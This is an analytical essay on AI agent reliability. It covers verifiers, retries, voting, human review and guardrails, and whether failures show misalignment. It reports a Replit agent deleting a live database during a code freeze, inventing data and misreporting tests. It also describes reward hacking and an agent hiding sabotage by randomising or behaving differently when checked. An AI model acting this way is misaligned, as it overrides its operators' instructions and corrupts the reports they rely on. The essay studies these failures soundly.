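Reward hacking, in which an agent games the check on its work, is harder to attribute to carelessness. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that passed a test with a result it had fabricated instead of computed. Even if the agent couldn't compute the result, that would not explain why it presented an invented one as real. But it may have put in a placeholder and forgotten to replace it, so someone would still have to read what the agent wrote before and after to rule that out.

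### How far to trust the categories

Which failures occur depends heavily on the scaffold, so firms that use the same model with different scaffolds could see very different patterns of failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of MAST's categories (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. These three make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST, and step repetition is the most common of its 14 categories.

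*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) compares failures in three systems. Incorrect code was the most common failure in AutoGen-Code (48%) and SWE-Agent (46%) but never occurred in RCLAgent, where 95% of failures involved missing a critical trace or querying metrics incorrectly. Some of this difference arises because the systems do different jobs. The samples also seem small, since the percentages could come from as few as 29, 39 and 19 failures, respectively.

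A scheme can also miss whole kinds of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 categories, drawn from research papers and from problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. By its count, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to categories with no counterpart in MAST. Many of these failures arise when people build, connect and maintain agent systems. MAST was not meant to cover them, but they matter just as much to a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent.

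The people and models that label failures make mistakes too. For *MASIF* (2026), two people reviewed 73 existing labels and both kept 64 of them. Between them they also found 21 failures that had no label, but only five of these were spotted by both. Missing labels were thus a bigger problem than wrong ones. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a model's choice of main failure matched a person's in 35 of 40 traces (87.5%).

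Classifications of agents' mistakes are least reliable when the categories are narrow. When Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the same mistakes, kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.66 for the ten families of mistakes but only 0.30 for the 78 individual types. Their broad finding about reasoning and planning is therefore more reliable than the share they report for any one type. Zhao and colleagues' two human reviewers worked separately and had high agreement, but both started from labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have brought their answers closer together.

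Perhaps the most common flaw in counts of agent errors is that they record symptoms as causes. If an agent misunderstands a database at step 5 and sends ten invalid queries as a result, a simple count gives ten tool-use errors and one misunderstanding. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed traces, avoids this by counting only the first subtask that fails and excluding errors the agent corrects. This works when the first failed subtask contains the cause, but an agent can also complete a subtask and later misremember its result.

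*ProbeAgent* goes further by using each explanation to design new tasks on which the agent should fail in the same way if the explanation is right. For example, if the explanation is that the agent forgets to deliver its results, it should also forget on a task with a different kind of file. The new tasks need reliable scoring, because a faulty test or a shortcut that the scoring program accepts could make a wrong explanation look right.

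### Which failures better models have reduced

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews earlier research and finds progress on single-turn tool use, short web navigation and narrow coding tasks. It also finds that adding scaffolding did not consistently make agents more reliable. Formatting errors were prominent in the traces that Deshpande and colleagues studied, which came from o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the failures that Rahman and colleagues studied began in reasoning or planning. Newer models probably make fewer formatting errors, though the two studies are hard to compare because they used different tasks and counted errors differently.

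Comparing a cause's share of failures between studies can also be misleading. Suppose an old model fails 100 tasks, 40 of them through formatting errors and 20 through poor checking. If a new model fails 30 fewer tasks through formatting errors and nothing else changes, the share of failures due to poor checking rises from 20% to 29%, even though the new model checks its work as well as the old one.

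Poor checking and failed recovery have persisted across several generations of models. They appear in MAST in 2025 and in both large studies of 2026, and *ProbeAgent*, from November 2026, still reports incomplete work, violated instructions and failed verification. One plausible reason is that many of these failures produce no error message. A wrong command usually produces one immediately, which helps the agent during a run and helps developers train the next model, but an analysis based on the wrong column of a table may not.

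None of these studies compares how often successive models make the same kinds of errors on the same tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested only models from 2025, so their results may overstate how often current agents make these errors. A better study would run old and new models on identical tasks in the same scaffold, hide each model's name from the people labelling the traces, and count each kind of failure per 100 tasks attempted, including harmful mistakes in runs that passed.

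## What checks, retries and restrictions can and cannot buy

Agents often fail to notice their own mistakes, but a firm can add its own check, run the agent again after a failure, or limit what the agent can do. If these measures work well enough, the firm doesn't have to wait for a more reliable model.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier is a person, test or model that accepts or rejects an agent's output. Suppose the agent is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of the correct outputs and a share f of the wrong ones. Of all outputs, p·a are then correct and accepted, and (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted work that is correct is

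p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f).

If an agent is right 70% of the time, 700 of every 1,000 outputs are correct. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct outputs (a = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) will accept 665 of the 700 correct outputs and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 92% of the 725 accepted outputs are correct. If f is 0.02, the verifier accepts only six wrong outputs, and 99% of the accepted outputs are correct.

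In the $900 job, this agent would lose $200 a task without a verifier. Before the cost of checking, each accepted output is worth an average of $17 with the first verifier and $91 with the second.

Rejecting wrong outputs matters much more here than recognising right ones. Raising a from 0.95 to 1 leaves the accuracy of accepted work at 92%. Real verifiers both accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that software tests can miss unusual cases, and that automatic checkers for mathematics often recognise only some valid answers. Missing an unusual case lets errors through, while rejecting a valid answer mostly wastes an attempt.

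### Why retrying doesn't make accepted work more accurate

After a rejection, the agent can try again. In the first example, the verifier accepts an output for 72.5% of tasks after one attempt and for 98% after up to three. But the same verifier checks every attempt, so the share of accepted outputs that are correct stays at 92%. The share of all tasks that end with a wrong accepted output rises from 6% to 8%, because more tasks end with an accepted output.

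Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If s = p·a + (1 − p)·f is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, the chance of getting a correct result within N attempts is

(p·a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of a correct result cannot exceed p·a / s, the accuracy of accepted work.

This formula applies to tasks of equal difficulty. When tasks differ, retrying can make accepted work less accurate. An agent like agent A might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the other 30%. On the first attempt, accepted work is again 92% correct. But the agent keeps retrying the tasks it can't do, and each new wrong output has a 20% chance of getting past the verifier. With up to five attempts, accepted work is only 78% correct. With unlimited attempts, it is 70% correct, the same as with no verifier.

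Most agents fall between these extremes, so a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half its tasks and 45% of the time on the rest. Of the outputs that pass on the first attempt, 92% are correct, compared with 84% of those that pass on the second. The $900 job needs 90%, so the firm should give a task to a person after one rejection.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems whose standard tests miss many errors. They had each model write at least 200 solutions to every problem, used the standard tests as the verifier, and then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of hidden tests. One accepted solution, which was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into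 whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because they contained no decimals.

Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that was accepted. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

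The tests used short problems and models from 2024 or earlier, so the best number of attempts will differ for a current agent. The ceiling still applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong outputs.

Later work shows that f depends on the agent as well as the verifier. On three sets of coding problems, Iyengar found that tests accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions when a more capable model had written them. Better models make fewer errors, but their errors are harder to catch. A firm should therefore measure f again when it changes its model, and also when the agent has been trained against the same check, since the agent may have learned to pass the check with wrong solutions.

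Iyengar recommends using a small trial with known answers to choose the number of attempts and checks. In his tests, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule he compared it with lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

### Voting and shared errors

An operator without a verifier can run the agent several times and take the most common answer. If the agent is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes is right with probability

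0.8⁵ + 5·0.8⁴·0.2 + 10·0.8³·0.2² ≈ 94%.

Shared errors remove much of this gain. Suppose misleading instructions cause all five attempts to go wrong in the same way on 15% of tasks, and the agent's other errors are independent. Its average success rate is still 80%, but voting over five attempts raises it only to 85%. Agent A, which fails the same tasks every time, gains nothing from voting. On tasks where an agent is usually wrong, voting can lower the success rate. A rate of 40% falls to 32% with five votes if the wrong answers agree.

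Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems at least once when given enough attempts, but its accuracy with majority voting stayed near 43%. Adding a different model may not help much either, because Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates.

Language models that act as judges share errors too. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so a majority vote would accept at least a third of the wrong answers. If an agent is right 70% of the time, at most 87.5% of the work that passes such a vote would be correct, even if the judges never rejected a right answer.

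Extra judges can even make accepted work less accurate, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most judges believe. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a large panel accepts 95% and 40%. Acceptance of wrong answers rises by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones, so the accuracy of accepted work falls from 86% to 85%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for such a fall on the mathematics problems but not on a set of difficult science questions.

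Voting also requires answers that can be compared before anyone acts on them. Five agents can vote on which flight to book, but they can't each book one and vote afterwards. Five strategy reports will rarely agree closely enough to produce a majority.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when errors are rare and independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

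Meyerson and colleagues, most of whom work at the technology company Cognizant, split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, they gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model answered with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the question until one answer had k more votes than any other.

If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct answer wins the vote with probability

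p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The probability of completing the whole task is the probability of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. If the model makes one error in a thousand moves, its chance of completing a million moves without voting is almost zero. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The researchers required a lead of three, which took more than three million calls to the model. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

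They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from faulty reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Errors still weren't fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Several features of the puzzle and the setup made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every move was small and about equally hard. A short description of the position contained everything the model needed, so it never saw a long history of its own mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues had found to cause more errors. Each move had one correct answer, and a program could check whether votes matched exactly. Finally, a wrong vote did not itself change the puzzle, because the system made a move only after the vote.

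Paying a supplier has few of these features. Someone must first work out the steps, the agent may need to find a discount in an old email, and a payment to the wrong account has consequences. Meyerson and colleagues accept that finding a good way to split a task is an open problem, and that some important tasks may be impossible to split. They also acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle. A firm that can specify a task this completely may often do better to write a program, which an agent could help write.

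### How much deployed agents do alone

Many firms keep agents reliable by letting them do only a little at a time. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or in pilots. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow people had laid out in advance.

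Short runs limit how far a mistake can spread. If a person checks the work after every ten steps, an early mistake spoils at most ten steps. But a hundred-step task then needs ten checks instead of one, and the agent can't run overnight unless somebody is available to do them.

Among the builders who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on human checks and 52% used language models as judges. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people check answers. In some systems, the judge sent doubtful answers to an expert, and people also reviewed a random sample of the answers it rated with high confidence. Without the random sample, a team could not estimate f, because it would not know how many wrong answers the judge had passed.

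Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability mainly through the design of the surrounding system. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and the study left out agents that never reached a pilot. The study ended in November 2025, so builders may since have let more capable agents run longer.

### When people can't review fast enough

Human review also limits how much an agent can add to a firm's output. If checking a task takes 30% as long as doing it, a person who only checks can review 3.3 tasks in the time it would take to do one. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, it will have done 2.7 of them correctly, however fast or cheap it is.

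He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that reached such a limit. They analysed 196,212 of its pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly met this target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

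The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

These shares overstate the decline in human effort. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number with written human comments still rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

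He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught enough errors, or the lost human reviews had rarely found any. These measures may also have missed a decline, because they don't count security flaws, service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so results may differ at other firms.

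A hurried reviewer catches fewer errors. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its reviewer accepts all correct work but misses one error in ten, 98% of the accepted work is correct. If fatigue makes the reviewer miss half the errors, that share falls to 89%, slightly below the break-even point in the $900 job.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute over whether people should keep reviewing code. Some developers see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, while others insist that a person must remain accountable for every change. The software company StrongDM takes the first position and tells its agents that people must not review their code. That policy makes sense only if its automated checks have a low f for the errors that matter, or if those errors cost little.

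In open-source AI projects, a few very productive people may account for much of the unreviewed work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap.

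### Permissions, staging, rollback and escalation

A verifier reduces the number of failures that get through. A guardrail, a fixed rule or filter that blocks or escalates certain actions, can also reduce how much each failure costs. Firms combine guardrails with other restrictions, and all of them have drawbacks.

| Restriction | How it limits harm | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can't change anything | A person has to carry out its suggestions |
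| Limits on spending or access | The largest possible loss is smaller | People have to handle anything above the limit |
| Staging | The agent's changes go to a copy of the system first | Delay, and the work of keeping the copy realistic |
| Rollback | Someone can undo a bad change | Backups, monitoring and the loss of later work |
| Escalation | A person decides on risky actions | Interruptions, and tasks that wait for an answer |

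Pan and colleagues describe a team whose agent has read-only access to a live system. It investigates faults and writes a report, but an engineer decides what to change. Suppose a complete repair is worth $100 and a correct diagnosis $40, while a wrong repair costs $900 and a wrong diagnosis wastes $10 of the engineer's time. An agent that is right 80% of the time would lose an average of $100 per fault if it made repairs itself, but earn $30 if it only reported. A perfect agent would earn $100 per fault by making repairs and only $40 by reporting, so the cost of read-only access grows as agents improve.

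Limits on access can also stop useful work. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment when its disk filled up could not have done so if it had been allowed to delete only its own files. But it would have had to stop or ask for more space, which might have delayed the project until morning.

Staging lets a firm test a change before it affects anyone. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had their agents work in an isolated copy of the live system, where automatic rules checked the results. But a copy with a hundred invented customers may not reveal a problem that appears with a million real ones, and some actions, such as phoning a customer, can't go through staging.

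The value of rollback depends on how quickly someone notices the failure. Suppose a successful task earns $100, an undetected failure costs $900, and a failure undone in time costs $50. If the firm catches 90% of failures in time, the average loss per failure is 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $900 = $135, and the break-even success rate falls from 90% to 57%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time then earns $53 a task before the cost of monitoring. If the firm catches only half, the average loss per failure is $475 and the same agent loses $15 a task. Backups are therefore little use without good monitoring. They also can't recall an email that revealed private data, or reverse a decision that a customer has already acted on.

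Escalation works best when a firm can say in advance which actions are risky, such as payments above $500 or any deletion of customer records. Asking the agent to escalate when its confidence is low is less reliable, because in Princeton's tests agents' stated confidence was a poor predictor of which tasks they would fail. But fixed rules interrupt many safe actions and miss any danger that nobody listed. Escalating too much also recreates the review problem, in which tired people approve requests they haven't read.

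These restrictions help explain how unreliable agents can already be useful, and why many firms still hesitate to let agents change live systems when only automated tests have checked the changes. To make agents more reliable this way, a firm has to use more staff time, accept delays or give the agent a narrower job.

### Which work has cheap and sound checks

Formal mathematics has the best verifiers. When an agent writes a proof in a language that a computer can check, the checking program accepts almost no wrong proofs, so an operator can have the agent retry as often as the budget allows. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Programs can also check part of some office work, such as whether accounts balance or an invoice matches an order and a delivery, but they can't detect whether the order itself was a mistake.

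Automated checks for software are fast but less sound. Programs can compile code and run thousands of tests in minutes, which gives coding agents an advantage over most other agents. But the project maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. More retries against the same tests would not have fixed this. Better tests would catch more errors in what the code does, but somebody has to write and maintain them. Tests are also less help in judging whether code is easy to understand.

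In most other professional work, the best available verifier is an expert. Pan and colleagues found that customer support, human resources and legal compliance required judgement that simple rules couldn't capture. In insurance, an agent's mistake might go unnoticed until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's treatment. An expert can catch some of these errors earlier, but the expert's time may cost much of what the agent saves.

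Developers are trying to make such checks cheaper by using models. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that splits a solution into pieces, uses a model to propose errors in each, and checks every proposed error with 16 votes. Checking one specific objection is easier than judging a whole solution. But the system can catch an error only if the model proposes it, and the 16 votes may all miss the same errors.

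A choice of research direction or company strategy is even harder to check. The result may take years to appear, experts disagree about it beforehand, and nobody can rerun the same year to compare two choices. Retries and votes add little, and a careful review can take as long as making the decision. Unless an agent is reliable by itself, a firm can't hand over these decisions without redoing much of the work.

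## Whether an unreliable agent is a misaligned one

Checks and restrictions limit the damage from a failure whatever its cause, but they work better against mistakes than against unwanted aims. Removing an agent's permission to delete files stops it from deleting them by mistake again, but an agent that pursues something its operator doesn't want may find another way to get it. Researchers disagree about whether to call both agents misaligned. An operator who sees only the missing files may not know whether the agent deleted them by mistake or in pursuit of an unwanted aim.

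### What happened at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Lemkin declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

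The fullest account is an article from The Register, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent told Lemkin that it was impossible to restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin's screenshots, and confirmation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad |
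| The agent was wrong that nobody could restore the data | Lemkin's posts |
| The agent had earlier invented data and misreported a test | Lemkin's posts |
| The agent "panicked" | Only the agent's own answers to Lemkin |
| The agent lied about restoring the data | An inference, since it may not have known |
| The agent invented data to hide the deletion | An inference that doesn't fit the reported order of events |

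The last claim appears as fact in the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). But Lemkin had complained about invented data before the deletion, and The Register lists a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate error. The same page calls the data loss permanent, although Lemkin got the data back.

The agent's talk of panic is also weak evidence. Lemkin asked it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A model trained on human writing will tend to answer such a question as an embarrassed employee would, whatever caused the deletion. The Stack also points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

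### Alignment as what a system tries to do

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined "intent alignment" as the property that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". He had proposed this narrow meaning in 2018, with the example of an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Under this definition, an assistant who sincerely believes that the person likes apples is aligned but mistaken. Learning more about the person's tastes would make the assistant more useful without making it more aligned.

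Under this definition, an agent can break an explicit instruction and still be aligned. Replit's agent may have lost track of the freeze. It may have mistaken the live data for test data, which was easy to do because Replit apps then used one database for both, according to SaaStr. Or it may have wrongly judged that Lemkin would prefer a quick repair to a request for permission. In each case, it would have been trying to do what he wanted. It would have been misaligned if it had taken the freeze into account and put finishing the job ahead of his wishes.

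The narrow definition is useful because it separates honest mistakes from malice, which may be more dangerous. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues explain in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) that intent alignment might prevent the most damaging behaviour, since anything the agent still got wrong would be by mistake.

It is hard to say what "trying" means for a language model. Kenton and colleagues note that nobody knows how to define it mathematically, and that it is unclear whether current systems have intentions. It is also hard to distinguish a false belief about what someone wants from a different aim. Suppose an agent fills an app with invented data so that it appears to work. One could say that the agent wrongly believed its user wanted an app that looked finished, or that it was aiming at appearances instead of what the user wanted. Christiano's definition doesn't settle which description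 is right.

### Alignment as what a system does

Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind start from the broader problem of how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". Such an agent needs both the right intentions and the competence to carry them out. They describe misalignment as a system not doing what people intended. By this standard, Replit's agent was misaligned even if it deleted the database by accident.

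They focus mainly on faults that come from a system's designers, such as a badly chosen reward or training environment. Keeping test data and live data in one database could count as such a fault. They treat harm from users who misuse a system or misunderstand its output as a separate issue.

Other AI researchers use "misaligned" differently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) contrast misaligned systems, which fail consistently, with incoherent ones, which fail inconsistently. A single accidental deletion would not be misalignment in their sense. Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit case as a failure of reliability.

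The behavioural definition is useful because an operator can observe whether an agent meets it, but it applies the word "misaligned" both to an agent that can't add up an invoice and to one that diverts the payment. The term "goal-level misalignment" separates the two cases because it covers only a stable tendency to pursue ends the operator doesn't want. An agent that ignores a freeze once because it gives the instruction too little weight fails Christiano's test at that moment, but it may not have such a tendency.

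### When the outcome doesn't reveal the aim

Even if Christiano's distinction is sound, it may be impossible to apply just by looking at a failure. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability or because it is inclined to act that way. Asking the agent doesn't settle which explanation is right because, as Kenton and colleagues warn, we don't know whether to trust its answer.

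The false statement about restoring the data shows the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made the statement up or not known about the recovery options. Replit's documentation explained that users could undo database changes, but nobody has shown that the agent had this information when it answered.

Ignorance seems more likely to me than a cover-up, to judge by what the agent gained.

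The agent admitted the deletion and rated its severity at 95 out of 100. The claim that the data was gone for good made the damage look worse, whereas a cover-up would normally make it look smaller.

The earlier incidents are better evidence of an unwanted aim. Lemkin complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and Gizmodo describes a fake algorithm that made the system appear to work. These errors all made the work look more finished than it was. An agent could learn to do this if its training rewarded software that appeared to work, which would be reward hacking. But the evidence comes from one frustrated user, and nobody has published the agent's full record.

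### Tests that could separate error from aim

A developer with a copy of the project could put the agent back in the same situation many times and vary the conditions.

| Test | Result that suggests an error | Result that suggests an aim | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task | The failure comes and goes | The failure recurs | An agent that lacks a skill also fails every time |
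| Compare the direction of errors | Errors point in different directions | Errors favour one end | A simple fault can also favour one end |
| Change the incentive, or whether the agent expects a check | The failure rate stays the same | The failure rate changes with the incentive or the check | Mentioning a check may just make the agent more careful |
| Compare the agent's notes with its report | Both contain the same mistake | The notes record a failure that the report denies | The notes may be incomplete |

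Whether an agent repeats a failure is, on its own, the weakest test of misalignment. On 20 July Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. But he also found that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent may simply have been bad at following a standing request.

The direction of errors is more informative. Suppose an agent checks equal numbers of passing and failing software tests and misreports 40 of them. If it were equally likely to err either way, about 20 of the errors would turn a failure into a pass, and the probability of 36 or more doing so would be about one in ten million. A result that lopsided rules out carelessness that is equally likely to err either way, but it doesn't establish that the agent was aiming for passes, because a process can be biased without having an aim, like a shop till that always rounds up.

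Changing the incentive helps to distinguish an aim from a fault like the till's. The developer could tell the agent in half the runs that a failed test will end the project, and in the other half that work will continue either way. If the agent falsely reports a pass in 30% of runs in the first condition and 10% in the second, an inability to read test results can't explain the difference. To test the effect of observation, the developer could tell the agent in some runs that its work will be checked, and in others only ask it to be careful. An agent that recognises the whole exercise as a test might behave well in every run.

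Concealment is the strongest sign that an unreliable agent is misaligned. If an agent's working notes record that a test failed but it tells the user that the test passed, it had the right information and reported something else. Even then, a developer would want to see this happen in several runs, because an agent can lose track of its notes.

These tests don't require a theory of what goes on inside the model. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar approach to an agent's incentives, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which it is reasonable to treat a system as pursuing an objective if doing so predicts its behaviour well. An agent that aimed to look finished would be expected to report false passes on new tasks, whereas one that was only confused about one database would not.

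### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues carried out a large version of the repetition test. They split a model's errors into bias, the part that is the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when all the error is consistent across runs and 1 when all of it comes from variation between runs.

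For coding, they score each software test as 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Suppose again that agents A and B both succeed 80% of the time, and that each task is a single test. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its error is 0.2, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, and its error-incoherence is 80%. Agent A always fails the same two tasks, so its error-incoherence is zero.

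The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the coding benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about AI risk, such as whether a model reports a survival instinct. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

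Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every kind of task. The difficulty of the questions can't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, accuracy was similar but errors were much less consistent in the longer runs. One commenter on LessWrong called the result trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't automatically raise the measure. On a single software test, error-incoherence equals p, the probability of passing, so it falls as the test gets harder.

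The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent, but their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as inconsistent or became more so. In the experiment with small models, increasing size reduced bias faster than variance, meaning the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

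Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected. Letting models reason more also made errors slightly more consistent in most cases, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short runs.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing goals that nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake, and think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

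### Whether scattered errors mean there is no goal

Agent A shows why bias is a poor measure of misalignment. If it fails two tasks every time because it lacks the skill, it gets the same bias score as an agent that sabotages those tasks every time, because their errors are equally consistent.

Variance can also mislead, because variation between runs can be part of a plan. An agent that deliberately spoiled one run in five, chosen at random to avoid attention, would have the same error-incoherence as agent B. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a good player often has to randomise, as in games where a predictable player loses.

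A further objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* gives the example of a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and questions why its high error-incoherence should be reassuring. The Hot Mess researchers replied that this would be a better position because any unwanted goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

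One defender of the study gave a stronger argument for a link between variance and goals. A capable system with a fixed wrong goal should usually know the best way to pursue it and so fail in a consistent direction, while a system that makes mistakes has no particular reason to fail the same way twice. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against a stable wrong goal, though the defender considered the study's evidence about much more capable AI extremely weak. The argument also doesn't cover a system that rarely pursues its goal, since 30 runs of a science question would probably never catch it doing so.

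Two other posts question what the results mean. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that scattered errors have at least three causes, each with its own remedy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models, so they can't support the paper's conclusion about the models.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between runs and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. They also acknowledged that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. The models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents. The study provides good evidence that long runs make errors less repeatable, but little evidence about whether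 an agent has unwanted aims, because it did not test whether models hide their errors or how those errors respond to incentives or observation.

### Who has to fix the problem, and who pays

If the deletion was a mistake, Replit was in the best position to prevent another. Masad announced changes within days, including separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. This protects live data whatever the agent's motive, but it doesn't stop false reports. If those came from training that rewarded the appearance of success, Replit could add checks, but the model's developer would probably have to change the training to remove the cause. A customer can only check the work or choose another product.

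The definition also affects what counts as progress in safety. Suppose a new model cuts an agent's failure rate from 20% of tasks to 5%, but both versions knowingly report a false success on 2% of tasks. Alignment has improved a great deal under the behavioural definition, but under Christiano's the agent may be no better aligned, only more competent, and the share of its failures that come from an unwanted aim has risen from 10% to 40%. Customers could not see this if the developer reported only the overall failure rate.

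Customers pay for reliability. Lemkin had spent more than $600 on top of his monthly plan in three and a half days. He went back to using Replit on 19 July, the day he reported that restoring the data had worked. Masad offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025), and Lemkin welcomed the planned changes. A deleted database is obvious and embarrassing, so a company has a strong commercial reason to prevent another.

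Money spent on preventing such failures counts as alignment spending under the behavioural definition, but under Christiano's it counts only where it changes what the agent tries to do. Customer demand can support that work when customers notice the unwanted behaviour, as Lemkin did with the fake data. But a customer who believes a false report has no reason to complain or to pay more for an honest agent.

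## Three views of what training for reliability does to an agent's goals

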